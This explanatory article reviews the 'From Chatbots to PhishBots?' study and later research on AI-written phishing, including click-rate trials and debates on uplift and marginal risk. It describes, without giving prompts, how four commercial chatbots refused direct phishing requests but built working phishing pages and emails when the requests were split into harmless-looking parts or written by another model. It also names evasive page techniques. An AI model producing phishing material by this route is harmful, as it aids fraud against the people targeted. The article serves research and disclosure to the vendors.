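# The "From Chatbots to PhishBots?" study of phishing made with commercial chatbots

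## What the study tested and what it found

*From Chatbots to Phishbots?* is a computer-security paper by Sayak Saha Roy, Poojitha Thota, Krishna Vamsi Naragam and Shirin Nilizadeh of the University of Texas at Arlington. They presented it in May 2024 at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the main conferences in the field. They tested whether four commercial chatbots of 2023 would produce working phishing websites and emails. The chatbots were ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5, the newer GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude, and Google's Bard, later renamed Gemini. All four did, though Bard performed much worse than the others on websites. The researchers also trained a prompt classifier, a separate model that labels a user's request as harmful or benign before the chatbot answers.

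### How phishing works

Phishing means using a false message or website to trick people into giving up passwords, other sensitive information or money. An attack usually begins with a message, most often an email, that appears to come from a bank, an employer or a well-known company. The message gives the reader a reason to hurry, such as an overdue invoice or an account about to close, and a link to a page that looks like the company's real login page. Whatever the victim types there goes to the attacker, who can then use the account.

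A chatbot can write the phishing message and the code for the page, but the attacker still has to find a web address and a host for the page, and a way to get the message to people.

Criminals had ways to save labour on phishing long before chatbots. A phishing kit is ready-made software, sold or shared among criminals, that lets people with little skill produce phishing pages. Greig (2026), in *Microsoft takes down 3 major phishing platforms used by Chinese cybercriminals*, describes a service called Iron Man whose subscribers get more than 2,300 pre-built pages imitating organisations such as postal companies, tax agencies and banks. Iron Man and two similar platforms enabled more than 750 million messages to Microsoft customers between January and October of that year. Another kit, EvilTokens, targeted Outlook email accounts, and its makers sold it over the messaging app Telegram, according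 to Roberts (2026), in *Microsoft and Coinbase probe leads to arrest of crooks behind 'EvilTokens'*.

Attacks made with the same kit resemble one another, so defenders who recognise the kit can find other attacks made with it. Defenders also rely on blocklists, shared lists of known malicious web addresses that browsers and security tools use to warn users or block pages. A blocklist helps only after somebody has noticed the malicious page, so attackers try to keep automated scanners from recognising it.

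The Arlington group saw a danger in chatbots because a model that writes a new page on demand might be as convenient as a phishing kit without producing pages that resemble one another. Security companies had years of practice at spotting kits and very little at spotting the output of language models.

### From one chatbot to four

The group's first study, in May 2023, tested only ChatGPT. In *Generating Phishing Attacks using ChatGPT*, Saha Roy, Naragam and Nilizadeh (2023) had three computer science graduate students obtain phishing pages from the model and counted how many requests each student needed. One specialised in security, one knew some from coursework, and one had never studied it. The authors judged that all three did about equally well, though the beginner needed 29 extra requests to cover the eight evasive techniques in the test, compared with 21 and 18 for the other two. With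 only one person at each level of experience, the results are weak evidence of whether experience matters. The authors also warned that all three students were technically proficient, and suggested repeating the exercise with people who were not.

In September of that year, Begou, Vinoy and colleagues (2023) in Grenoble reported similar results with ChatGPT in *Exploring the Dark Side of AI*. The four-model study went online on 29 October as the preprint *From Chatbots to PhishBots?* (2023), subtitled *Preventing Phishing scams created using ChatGPT, Google Bard and Claude*. A revised version followed in March 2024. The US National Science Foundation, which helped fund the work, lists the conference version in its repository as *From Chatbots to Phishbots?* (2024), subtitled *Phishing Scam Generation in Commercial Large Language Models*. Both titles refer to the same study, though one of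 its experiments changed between the first preprint and publication. The paper won a Distinguished Paper Award at the conference, Lopez (2024) reported for the university in *UTA researchers work to prevent AI phishing scams*.

### Getting the models to comply

All four models refused direct requests for a phishing attack but fulfilled requests for parts of one that looked harmless. The models could also write more such requests themselves. The researchers used the ordinary public versions of the chatbots and needed no jailbreak, which is a prompt written to make a model ignore its guardrails (the training or filtering meant to make it refuse harmful requests).

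The study tested eight types of attack, all already described in the security literature. One was a plain fake login page. The other seven were evasive, including pages behind a CAPTCHA or a QR code and false pop-up login windows.

Two graduate students and one undergraduate, all in computer science, first worked through these attacks by hand with every model. Most of the effort went into the look of the page, which took between eight and nine requests on average. Adding an evasive technique took from one or two more requests to nine, and Bard required the most for every technique. As in their May paper, Saha Roy and colleagues found that security experience made little difference, but noted that all the students were technically proficient. They had earlier suggested recruiting people without technical skills but did not do so here. Even the least experienced student had taken some security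 coursework, while the beginner in the May paper had taken none. The study is therefore weak evidence about what a complete novice could do with a chatbot, even though novices feature prominently in its account of the threat.

### How good the websites were

For the main evaluation, the researchers switched to requests that the models had written, because an attacker who wanted hundreds of pages would be unlikely to write every request by hand. Each model produced ten websites of each type, for a total of 80 per model and 320 in all. Three coders scored every site on appearance and function. For appearance, they used a scale from 1 (hardly resembles the target) to 5 (almost indistinguishable from it) and averaged their scores. For function, they gave a site one point only if it included everything the request had asked for.

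| Model | Fully working sites, of 80 | Plain login pages working, of 10 | Worst result for any type, of 10 | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 72 | 10 | 8 | About half the sites averaged above 4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 65 | 9 | 6 | Middle of the range |
| Claude | 64 | 10 | 5 | Middle of the range |
| Bard | 41 | 8 | 2 | About 80% averaged 2.8 or lower |

The gap between GPT-4 and Bard is too wide to be due to sampling chance, but the one-site difference between GPT-3.5 and Claude is not meaningful. None of the models had much trouble with plain login pages, the most common form of phishing site. Their totals were lowered by failures on false pop-up windows and on clickjacking, which places a hidden page under something the visitor means to click.

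The appearance scores deserve more caution than the function scores, because judging how a page looks is more subjective than checking whether it contains a requested feature. Three coders judged whether a page looked "very close" to a bank's real site, and they knew they were grading imitations. The paper does not report how closely the three agreed. The study also did not show the pages to members of the public, so the scores measure likeness to the real site, not how many visitors would have typed in a password.

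### The blocklist test

A convincing, working phishing page is of little use to a criminal if browsers block it within the hour. The study therefore compared how well anti-phishing tools detected chatbot-made and human-made phishing sites. The method differed between the two versions of the paper.

In the preprint, Saha Roy, Thota and colleagues (2023) compared detection of the 160 chatbot-made sites that scored best for appearance and function with detection of 160 human-made sites. They copied 140 of the human-made sites from designs in eCrimeX, the Anti-Phishing Working Group's database of reported phishing, using 20 for each of seven attack types. Blocklists rarely contain fake pop-up windows, so the coders built the last 20 themselves. The researchers made sure that none of the 320 sites could collect or pass on data, and put them all on the same commercial host. They then reported every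 site to eCrimeX, Google Safe Browsing and PhishTank, three lists that many security tools depend on. They checked each site every hour for up to seven days, or until the host took it down, using VirusTotal, a service that collects results from 80 anti-phishing tools. Detection scores for the two groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.305).

For the published version, Saha Roy and colleagues no longer selected the best sites. They used all 320 chatbot-made sites and 320 human-made ones, and again found no significant difference overall, though this time they didn't report a p-value. But the tools caught Bard's evasive sites more often than those of the other models, which the researchers attribute to poor implementation, since a page that fails to carry out its evasive trick is easier to catch. The published version still gives the number of designs copied from eCrimeX as 140, although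 40 for each of seven types makes 280. The 140 is probably left over from the smaller test.

Removing the selection answers an obvious complaint about the preprint, that the researchers had tested only their best pages, but it creates a different problem. By the function scores, 78 of the 320 chatbot-made sites lacked at least one requested feature, and a site that lacks its evasive feature cannot be used to test whether that feature evades detection.

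Both versions of "From Chatbots to PhishBots?" conclude that chatbot-made sites were about as resilient as human-made ones, though the published version excludes Bard's sites from this conclusion. The statistics don't support so strong a claim. A p-value of 0.305 means that if the two kinds of site were equally easy to detect, a gap at least as large as the observed one would still appear by chance in about three experiments out of ten. The data are compatible with no difference, but they may also be compatible with a difference large enough to matter to a criminal or a bank. To show that two groups are equivalent, researchers have to decide beforehand how small a difference would count as negligible and then show that the plausible range of differences lies within that limit, but neither version gives a limit or a range.

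The researchers used a paired t-test, which matches each item in one group with a partner in the other, but they do not explain what they matched. If they compared the averages for the eight attack types, they had eight pairs, and with so few, only a large and consistent difference would have reached significance.

The set-up also limited what the test could measure. Every site sat on the same host and the researchers reported all of them, so the comparison isolates the content of the page. That is good experimental practice, but it leaves out the age and reputation of a web address, which real defenders also check, and the need for somebody to find a page before anyone can report it. The choice of human-made sites may also have skewed the result. Designs enter eCrimeX because someone has already caught them, and security tools can more easily detect a copy of a design they have processed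 before. This would raise the detection rate for human-made sites and make the chatbots' pages seem harder to detect by comparison. The study still supports the modest but useful finding that the security tools of 2023 had no obvious advantage against pages written by the three better models.

### The emails

The email experiment was larger but less informative. The researchers collected 2,109 real phishing emails from eCrimeX, including bank scams, theft of account credentials and fake job offers, and found no misclassified messages in a random sample of 100. They used GPT-4 to turn each email into a prompt meant to reproduce it, and all four models wrote emails from these prompts. The researchers then used software to compare the new emails with the originals.

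GPT-4 scored highest, with 0.54 on BLEU and 0.68 on Rouge-1. Claude scored 0.51 and 0.65, GPT-3.5 0.47 and 0.60, and Bard 0.46 and 0.58, so Bard was much closer to the rest here than it had been with websites. Both measures run from 0 to 1 and count shared wording. BLEU counts how many short runs of words in the new text also occur in the original, and Rouge-1 counts how many single words the two have in common. Researchers developed BLEU for machine translation, where a human translation is a sensible standard and the goal is roughly to match it.

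Similarity to the original is an odd way to judge a phishing email. GPT-4 had written each request to recreate a particular message, so the request already contained details from that message. If the original told a customer that a subscription had lapsed, the request would include that detail, and the new email would repeat many of the same words for that reason alone. A model would also score lower for writing a far more persuasive email that departed from the original than for faithfully reproducing a clumsy scam.

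The study used two other measures that come a little closer to measuring quality. Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model, here the older GPT-2, and a low score suggests fluent prose. GPT-4 scored 15 and the others between 18 and 22. GPT-4 also had the highest score, 0.72, for topic coherence, which estimates whether the parts of a text keep to one subject. Fluency matters somewhat in phishing because people have learned to treat bad grammar as a warning sign. But nobody received any of these emails, and none of the four measures shows whether a reader would have clicked. The experiment does show that all four chatbots would write phishing emails in quantity from requests prepared by another chatbot. The conference reviewers accepted the paper with a single noteworthy concern, its limited treatment of email and text.

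### Disclosure to the companies

Saha Roy and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They sent the steps to reproduce the attacks, the prompts, and a link to their classifier in case the companies wanted to use it. When the preprint appeared in October 2023, they were still waiting to hear from Anthropic and Google. In the published version, they report no reply from Anthropic and no decision by OpenAI. Google had accepted the report as a vulnerability and given it the highest severity rating for a fix. The researchers were withholding their Bard prompts until Google confirmed an adequate patch.

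## Whether the study shows that attackers gain anything

A criminal gains from a chatbot only if it lets him do something he couldn't do before, or work faster or more cheaply. Researchers call this gain uplift, meaning how much better an attacker does with an AI model than without it. Marginal risk is the risk a technology adds for society, beyond what existing tools already make possible and given existing defences. Uplift can be large while marginal risk stays small. For instance, a chatbot might enable a complete beginner to build a passable phishing page, but if browsers block nearly all such pages, the public is hardly worse off.

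### The argument that chatbots help

Saha Roy and colleagues argue that chatbots open phishing to people who lack the skill for it. They say anyone could use ChatGPT, Claude and Bard for free, whereas running an open model locally took hardware, time and expertise. The attacks needed no jailbreak, they report, though the coders did disguise their purpose. Coders with different amounts of security knowledge did about equally well, and because the models could generate further prompts, an attacker would have to design prompts by hand only once. On this view, someone who could not have coded a fake pop-up login window can now get one on request, along with many more that imitate other brands.

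In *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models*, Hazell (2023) focused more on the economics of spear phishing, which is phishing tailored to each recipient. Tailoring takes research and writing for every message, so attackers have reason to reserve it for valuable targets. Hazell had GPT-3.5 write short biographies of British Members of Parliament from their Wikipedia pages, then generated personalised emails to more than 600 of them for a fraction of a cent each. He estimated that Anthropic's Claude could write 1,000 such emails for $10 in under two hours. At that price, attackers could afford to tailor messages to ordinary people too.

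Automated spear phishing was not new. Hazell describes an earlier system, SNAP_R, that wrote targeted phishing tweets six times faster than a person could, but building it took considerable expertise. Hazell had no formal background in cybersecurity and completed the main steps of his own campaign in a few hours.

### The objection from marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that showing a model can produce harmful content does not show that it adds risk. For example, language models can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but the same information is already on the internet. They wanted to know how much risk comes from open models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download, beyond the risk from closed models such as ChatGPT and older technology such as web search.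 They proposed six steps for a complete assessment and used them to grade seven earlier papers, including Hazell's.

| Step | What the analyst has to establish | Mark for Hazell |
|---|---|---|
| Threat identification | Who would attack, how, and with what resources | Full |
| Existing risk | How much of this harm occurs without the models | Partial |
| Existing defences | What already stops it, and how well | None |
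| Evidence of marginal risk | What the models add, given the risk and defences that exist | None |
| Ease of defence | Whether defenders can adapt to anything new | Partial |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | What the analysis takes for granted | None |

Kapoor and colleagues found six of the seven papers insufficient by themselves to show added risk, though they don't call them flawed. One reader objected that Hazell had shown that language models help spear phishing to scale, and asked how that could be no evidence of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues replied that he had shown the models could help write the content, but not that the emails would get past spam filters or operating system protections, or that open models were riskier than closed ones. They added that AI-written emails might well be more effective than manual ones, but made no claim either way.

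The Arlington study was not among the seven. It tested closed models, so the relevant comparisons are with phishing kits, web search and open models. It does somewhat better than Hazell's paper on the same six steps, but it has the same gap in the middle.

Saha Roy and colleagues clearly describe the threat, in which an attacker prompts a chatbot for a phishing page and an email, hosts the page, puts the link in the email and sends it. They say little about who the attacker is, except that he may not have much technical skill. To describe the existing risk, they mention phishing kits and cite $52 million in reported losses from phishing in a year, but they don't estimate how much time or money it takes to make a page without a chatbot. They tested existing defences against the websites in the blocklist experiment, but they never ran the emails through a spam filter.

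The study doesn't compare attackers who have chatbots with attackers who don't, so it provides no evidence of marginal risk. For the fifth step, the researchers offer their prompt classifier as a new defence. For the last step, they acknowledge that all their coders were technically proficient, but they don't examine a much bigger assumption, that the work of making pages and emails is what limits phishers.

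Hazell's paper also casts some doubt on the study's comparison with open models. In early 2023 he tried an open model through HuggingChat, a website that hosts such models, so he didn't have to run it on his own hardware. On a superficial reading, its email was about as good as GPT-3.5's, although its output varied more. If every commercial chatbot had refused to help a phisher, he could have used an open model instead, at least for emails.

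### Capability without a comparison

The study measured what the models can produce, but not how much they add to what attackers can already do (uplift). No comparison group did the same tasks with only web tutorials or a phishing kit, so the results can't show how much time the chatbots saved or whether they made possible any attacks that would otherwise have failed. The coders built some fake pop-up windows by hand for the blocklist test, but the researchers don't report how long this took or how it compared with using a chatbot. The coders were also all computer science students, who could probably have built a plain login page unaided.

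The three coders got similar results despite having different amounts of security knowledge, but this does not establish that chatbots make such knowledge unnecessary. They would also have done equally well if the task required only general programming skill, which they all had. Having the same people attempt the task without a chatbot would distinguish these explanations by showing whether the expert then does better than the others.

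In the blocklist test, security tools caught chatbot-made pages about as often as human-made ones, so an attacker who can already make or buy good pages wouldn't evade detection any better by using a chatbot. But someone who couldn't make a page at all would gain a lot by reaching the ordinary criminal standard, unless a phishing kit would have let him do that anyway. A kit may cost money, and the buyer has to find and trust a criminal seller, but it also spares him from designing anything.

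The blocklist test also could not show whether the variety of chatbot-made pages gives them an advantage over phishing kits. Variety would help an attacker most when defenders have found one of his pages and are searching for the rest, and in the test the defenders did not have to search.

The objection also has a weakness. In their reply about Hazell, Kapoor and colleagues asked for evidence that the emails get past existing defences, but an attacker can profit from a chatbot even if his emails get past them no more often than before. If filters stop 99 of every 100 phishing emails, whether a person or a chatbot wrote them, a phisher who can send ten times as many for the same money will still reach ten times as many people.

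Whether producing content faster leads to more attacks depends on how much other work an attack takes. If a campaign takes ten hours and eight of them go into writing the page and the email, a chatbot that did this instantly would cut the work by 80%. If the writing takes one hour, and hosting, sending and using the stolen accounts take nine, the chatbot would cut the work by only 10%. Neither Saha Roy and colleagues nor Kapoor and colleagues report how real phishers divide their time.

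### How to measure uplift

A randomised experiment can measure uplift directly. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without a chatbot. The uplift in success is *p*₁ − *p*₀, where *p*₁ is the share who succeed with the chatbot and *p*₀ is the share who succeed without it.

Mishra and Varshney (2025), in *Jailbreaking Generative AI*, ran a small trial at the Indian Institute of Technology Jammu. They recruited 30 first-year undergraduates from outside computer science who had no experience of phishing or web development. The students had to write a phishing email and build a matching page that asked for a username and password. Fifteen could use anything on the internet except AI tools, and the other 15 could use only AI tools. All 15 students in the AI group finished, taking about three hours, but only 3 in the internet group did, after an average of about seven hours.

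The uplift was therefore 80 percentage points (1.00 − 0.20). If chatbots made no difference, a gap this wide would arise by chance about once in 100,000 such trials. This is much better evidence that chatbots help people without technical training than the Arlington study provides. It is also evidence against the idea that a web search would have helped them just as much.

But the trial ended once the students had made the material. They sent no emails and collected no real credentials. Mishra and Varshney didn't test the students' work against security tools or on recipients, and they had no group using a phishing kit, the obvious alternative for a criminal who can't write code. The students had all passed a demanding engineering entrance exam, so they may have learned faster than most beginners. The lead researcher also watched every session knowing who was using a chatbot, which could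 have biased the judgment of what counted as finished.

A biology trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), shows how researchers can control such a comparison more tightly. Both groups had internet access, but only one had language models and training in how to use them. The researchers used firewalls on the network and on the devices they supplied to block the other group from all known AI tools, including the AI summaries in search engines. People in that group could read discussion forums but not post in them, and could not ask for help by email or messaging app. The trial ran for eight weeks, with four-hour sessions five days a week, which gave participants time to get stuck and recover.

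A phishing trial on this model would need at least three groups, all with ordinary internet access. One would have nothing more, one would also have a chatbot, and one would also have a disabled copy of a phishing kit. A fourth group, with both the kit and the chatbot, would show what a chatbot adds for criminals who already have good tools. Participants should include both people with no technical training and people with experience, because the uplift may differ greatly between them. The researchers would record the hours and money spent, then test the finished material against spam filters and blocklists, and in a sealed test with consenting recipients and dummy passwords. The people scoring the results should not know which tools each participant had used.

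Such a trial would have to be far larger than the one in Jammu. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 60% to 70%, researchers would need roughly 350 people in each group. The trial would measure how well people phish when told to, but it still wouldn't show how many more people would take up phishing because chatbots had made it easier.

### Phishing in OpenAI's risk framework

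AI companies face a related question when they decide which capabilities need special safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder. The novelty requirement resembles a test of marginal risk, since harm that existing tools already cause in the same way is not novel.

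Cybersecurity is one of the areas the framework tracks, but its thresholds are far above ordinary phishing. OpenAI defines a model as High if it can develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial plants. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, a model reaches the higher Critical level if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model the company placed at that level.

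Writing a phishing page or email meets neither definition. A phishing email can start a serious intrusion, but a model that ran the whole operation would qualify because of what it did after the email. These thresholds may change. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing another version of the framework.

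This does not mean that OpenAI permits phishing, and its chatbots refused direct requests for it in the Arlington study. It is also weak evidence about marginal risk, because phishing often does harm through many modest losses, and a framework built to catch severe and novel harms could miss a steady rise in such losses.

### Where the two sides part

The sides disagree, first, about whether making content is what holds phishers back. Saha Roy and colleagues and Hazell both treat it as a cost that chatbots remove. Kapoor and colleagues fault Hazell for not examining whether such content is already cheap to make without AI. The Jammu trial suggests that making content is an obstacle for untrained students with a web browser, but it may not be one for a criminal who can get a phishing kit.

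They also disagree about whether chatbot providers can recognise requests for phishing emails. Saha Roy and colleagues built their classifier on the premise that providers can. Kapoor's side doubts this because the text of a phishing email may be entirely innocent, and even Hazell concedes that a request for one is hard to tell from a request for marketing copy. If providers can't tell the two apart, guardrails on commercial chatbots will do little to stop phishing emails, however much chatbots turn out to help attackers.

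## What later experiments and crime records show

Neither the Arlington researchers nor Hazell sent their emails to anyone. Several groups have since sent model-written phishing emails to people and counted how many clicked. None of them tested chatbot-made websites, the Arlington study's main subject, so their results are relevant only to the study's emails.

### Tailored emails at a German university

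Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of tailoring, reported in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. They sent phishing emails to 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig as part of the university's regular security training. They assumed an attacker who starts with only a list of email addresses. A program searched the web for each address, and language models turned the results into a short profile and then an email. The researchers ran small open models on their own hardware, because a careful criminal might not want an AI company to see his requests. However, they had trained the model that wrote the emails on examples from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

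The search found information about 4,010 employees. Of these, 3,310 got an email tailored by the models, 100 got one that a senior security researcher had tailored by hand, and 600 got a generic email. The other 3,731 employees, about whom the search found nothing, also got a generic email. The generic email was either a password-reset message written by a human or a staff survey invitation written by GPT-4o.

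| Type of email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate, of delivered emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, human-written | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, model-written | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Tailored by models | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Tailored by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

The two generic emails did about equally well, and together they drew clicks from 3.9% of recipients. Czybik and colleagues' headline figure for the model-tailored emails is 10.0% of emails sent, rather than of emails delivered.

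The paper reports a 2.74-fold gain, but dividing 10.0 by 3.9 gives about 2.6. The reported figure matches a comparison of all the tailored emails (354 clicks from 3,276), including the 99 by the human expert, with all the generic ones (144 from 3,653). So the human's emails slightly inflate a gain that the paper credits to language models. *AI Goes Phishing*, a press release from the lead author's institute, BIFOLD, gives 2.4, which fits a comparison with the human-written generic email alone.

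All of these ratios compare different kinds of people. Everyone who got a tailored email had some public information online, but 85% of the delivered generic emails went to people who had none, and those people clicked less often (3.6%). Among employees with public information, generic emails drew 32 clicks from 547 deliveries (5.9%). The researchers had picked those employees at random, so this is the fairer baseline, and it reduces the gain from tailoring to about 1.8-fold. A gap that wide would still arise by chance in only about 1 in 1,000 such experiments.

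Some of the remaining gain may come from the topics of the emails. The tailored ones mostly offered opportunities such as conference invitations and research collaborations, while the human-written generic email resembled the password-reset messages that staff had already seen in training. Two such training campaigns in 2024 had drawn clicks from 5.3% and 7.0% of recipients, so a generic email can do much better than 3.9%. Including an untailored conference invitation in the experiment would have helped separate the effect of topic from that of tailoring.

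Czybik and colleagues regard 10% as a lower bound, because the models were small and the university had warned staff that an exercise was coming. They had also put their server on the spam filter's list of approved senders, which could have raised the figure. This seems to have mattered little, because the university's commercial filter flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails when they tested it. Kapoor and colleagues had faulted Hazell for not showing that his emails would get past such defences, and this test is some evidence that such emails can, though from one institution.

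Employees with the most public information were the least likely to click on a tailored email: 6.3% did, compared with more than 12% of those with less public information. Generic emails drew clicks from 5.5% of the same group, so tailoring made almost no difference for them. Czybik and colleagues found that when the models had a long profile, they paraphrased more and drifted away from the person's interests. A survey of 180 American workers makes this a plausible explanation for the low click rate. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) showed the workers phishing emails that GPT-4o had written with four levels of personal detail. Each extra level raised by 28% the odds that someone would say they'd open the link, but wrong or vague details made people suspicious. The workers knew the emails were fake, and the survey measured only what they said they would do.

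The human expert in Braunschweig worked from the same kind of information and had five minutes to read it and two to write. The expert's click rate was more than twice the models'. Because only 99 emails were delivered, the expert's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 34%, but even 17% is well above 10%. The models clearly left a lot of persuasive material unused, and better models would presumably use more of it.

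### Generic emails in large workplaces

As in the Braunschweig test, generic emails written by a human and a model performed about equally well in *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024), which tested 9,129 employees of a large public university. A communications professional and GPT-4 each wrote three emails from identical instructions, and all six appeared to come from inside the university. The human's emails drew clicks from 10.92% of recipients and GPT-4's from 12.15%.

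The topic of an email affected clicks far more than whether GPT-4 or a human wrote it. More than 21% of recipients clicked on a request from their supervisor, whoever had written it, and fewer than 5% clicked on a job offer. The difference between the two writers was significant only for an email about solar eclipse glasses, where 10.3% clicked on GPT-4's version and 6.7% on the human's. Each wrote only one email per topic, so GPT-4 may have happened to produce one good draft. The researchers also edited the human's emails to match GPT-4's in sender, subject, personal detail and urgency, which would have hidden any advantage the human had in choosing those things.

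Weinz and colleagues tested traditional, QR-code and model-written phishing on 36,699 recipients in several organisations. According to a summary by Czybik and colleagues, click rates exceeded 30%, particularly in smaller companies, and model-written emails sometimes outperformed traditional ones.

If chatbot emails only tie with human-written ones, a criminal who writes well, or who copies a template that already works, gets no more clicks by having a chatbot write his generic emails. This supports the sceptics, since templates are easy to find and the human-written email in Braunschweig was adapted from one. But a criminal who writes poor English or German would gain a great deal by matching a communications professional, and neither university experiment included emails by anyone like that.

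### What a click costs

Czybik and colleagues spent $20 on web searches and estimate that renting a graphics card for the 50 hours of computing would have cost about $100. For 4,010 emails, that is $0.03 each. If 10% of recipients click, the cost per click is

$0.03 ÷ 0.10 = $0.30.

Some of those people would have clicked on a generic email anyway. The cost of each additional click is

$0.03 ÷ (0.100 − 0.039) ≈ $0.49,

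or about $0.73 with the fairer baseline of 5.9%. These figures leave out hosting the page, sending the emails and losing some of them to filters, and they treat a generic email as free to write.

Leaving out the cost of sending can change which emails look cheaper per click. Suppose it costs *c* dollars to get one email to one person. A click then costs *c* ÷ 0.039 with generic emails and (*c* + 0.03) ÷ 0.10 with tailored ones, so the tailored emails are cheaper per click only if *c* is more than about two cents. An attacker who can send millions of emails for less than that each, and never runs out of addresses, does better by sending more generic ones. Tailoring makes sense when targets are scarce. An attacker who wants to get into one particular company has a limited number of employees to email, so 49 cents is a low price for each additional click.

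Tailoring emails by hand costs much more. The expert in Braunschweig needed seven minutes per email, which at an assumed wage of $20 an hour comes to about $2.33 per email and $9.60 per click. The models got fewer clicks per email but were roughly 30 times cheaper per click. This result is the best evidence so far for Hazell's forecast that language models would make it affordable to tailor phishing to ordinary people. It gives much weaker support to the idea that chatbot companies control the supply, because the attack ran on open models.

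Only some of the people who click become victims. In the experiment by Bethany and colleagues, 44% of those who clicked also entered data. They also describe an older study of real phishing campaigns, in which at least 7.42% of visitors gave up their credentials and later suffered fraudulent transactions. At those rates, $0.30 per click works out to roughly $0.70 to $4 per victim. The rates come from other people and other emails, so this estimate is rough, but even $4 is very little if the stolen account belongs to a company or has money in it.

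### Where the 54% figure comes from

Microsoft (2025) reported a much more alarming figure in its annual *Digital Defense Report*. According to PC Gamer's *People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often*, the report gave click rates of 54% for AI-automated phishing emails and 12% for standard attempts. The research review *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeats both figures, giving the first for "AI-enabled phishing operations" and the second for "traditional campaigns".

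The figures almost certainly come from an experiment with 101 volunteers by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024). *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* reports the same two percentages, and Microsoft lists it among its references. The researchers divided the volunteers, mostly students and others connected with universities, into four groups of about 25. An adapted spam email drew clicks from 12% of its recipients. An email by human experts drew clicks from 54%, as did emails that an AI system tailored and sent without human help, at about four cents each. When a person checked the AI's work first, the click rate was 56%.

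So the gap between 54% and 12% is the difference between a careful email and a crude one. The human experts did exactly as well as the AI, although PC Gamer's headline compares AI attempts with "human ones". The groups were also small. With 25 people, an observed rate of 54% is compatible with a true rate between 35% and 72%. The volunteers had signed up to receive what the researchers called targeted marketing emails, which may partly explain why they clicked much more often than the staff in Braunschweig. *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), the journal version, reports the same experiment with the same click rates, so it shouldn't count as a second confirmation.

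The trial suggests that AI had become better at phishing since an earlier experiment from Heiding's group, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023). In that experiment, which had 112 participants, GPT-4's emails drew clicks from 30–44% of recipients, while emails that people designed with a set of persuasion rules drew 69–79%. A year later, in the trial, the AI's emails did as well as the experts'. But the newer AI emails also contained far more detail about each recipient than the experts' email, which was the same for everyone in its group, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better models.

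Click rates were much lower among older people. For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 chatbot-written emails to 108 volunteers from two seniors' groups in California, one to three each. Twelve volunteers (11%) clicked, a rate of about 4.5% per email. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails, which may have made them more careful. The experiment shows that phishing emails from commercial chatbots work on some older people, but it can't show whether chatbots make them any easier to deceive, because Heiding and Lermen sent no human-written emails for comparison.

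### What criminals use

Criminals almost certainly use language models. Heiding and Lermen worked with Reuters journalists, who documented scam factories in Southeast Asia where captors forced abducted people to use language models on their targets. Heiding and Lermen also cite OpenAI's report that it had disrupted more than forty malicious networks that used its models. That count covers several kinds of abuse and leaves out any networks OpenAI didn't catch.

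The share of phishing that involves AI is far less certain. Chen and colleagues cite an industry report in which 82.6% of the phishing emails analysed showed signs of AI use. The figure is worth following up but too weak to rely on, because it depends on how well the vendor's software recognises AI-written text, and "signs of AI use" could cover anything from a corrected comma to a fully automated campaign. Independent measurement is scarce. Chen and colleagues describe only one of the 56 core works in their review as a study of traits "in the wild", a 2025 Internet Measurement Conference paper on fraudulent business emails.

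Phishing kits are still on the market. Microsoft detected 8.3 billion phishing emails in the first quarter of 2026, Cybersecurity Dive reported, with a surge in the use of QR codes. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flagged 8.3B Phishing Emails in Q1 as QR Codes, CAPTCHAs Rise* describes kits for sale or lease that spare attackers from building their own infrastructure. Activity from one of them, Tycoon2FA, fell by 15% in March after Europol and its partners disrupted it. If making the page were the main obstacle for phishers, free chatbots would probably have reduced this trade by now. Criminals still pay for kits, which suggests that they need something a chatbot doesn't provide, such as working infrastructure. This supports the sceptics, though kit makers may well be using chatbots themselves.

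### Whether losses have risen

Records of harm show no clear effect of AI so far, but an effect would be easy to miss. Intruders got in by phishing in 8% of the cases that Microsoft's incident response team handled in the 2024 financial year, and in 6% in 2025. The team did not find the entry point in about a fifth of cases, and some of the intruders who logged in with valid accounts may have phished the passwords earlier. The figures also cover intrusions into organisations, so they leave out most fraud against individuals.

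Figures from different companies can vary widely. Czybik and colleagues cite the security firm Barracuda as linking 66% of data breaches to spear phishing alone. Barracuda and Microsoft have different customers and count different things, so neither number is a good basis for an argument.

Microsoft also reported that attacks on user accounts rose by 32% in the first half of 2025, and suggested that AI-written lures might be part of the reason. But by its own count, more than 97% of such attacks are attempts to guess passwords, which don't require a lure. Bethany and colleagues similarly suggest that language models may be to blame for a 15% rise in phishing incidents between 2022 and 2023 at the university they studied, but they give no evidence of who or what wrote the emails.

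Complaints to the FBI have the same limitation. Reported phishing attacks rose from about 115,000 in 2019 to 300,000 in 2023, according to Heiding and colleagues, but ChatGPT came out late in that period, in November 2022. Americans aged 60 and over reported losing nearly $4.9 billion to online fraud in 2024, but that total includes many kinds of fraud besides phishing and doesn't separate out fraud that used AI.

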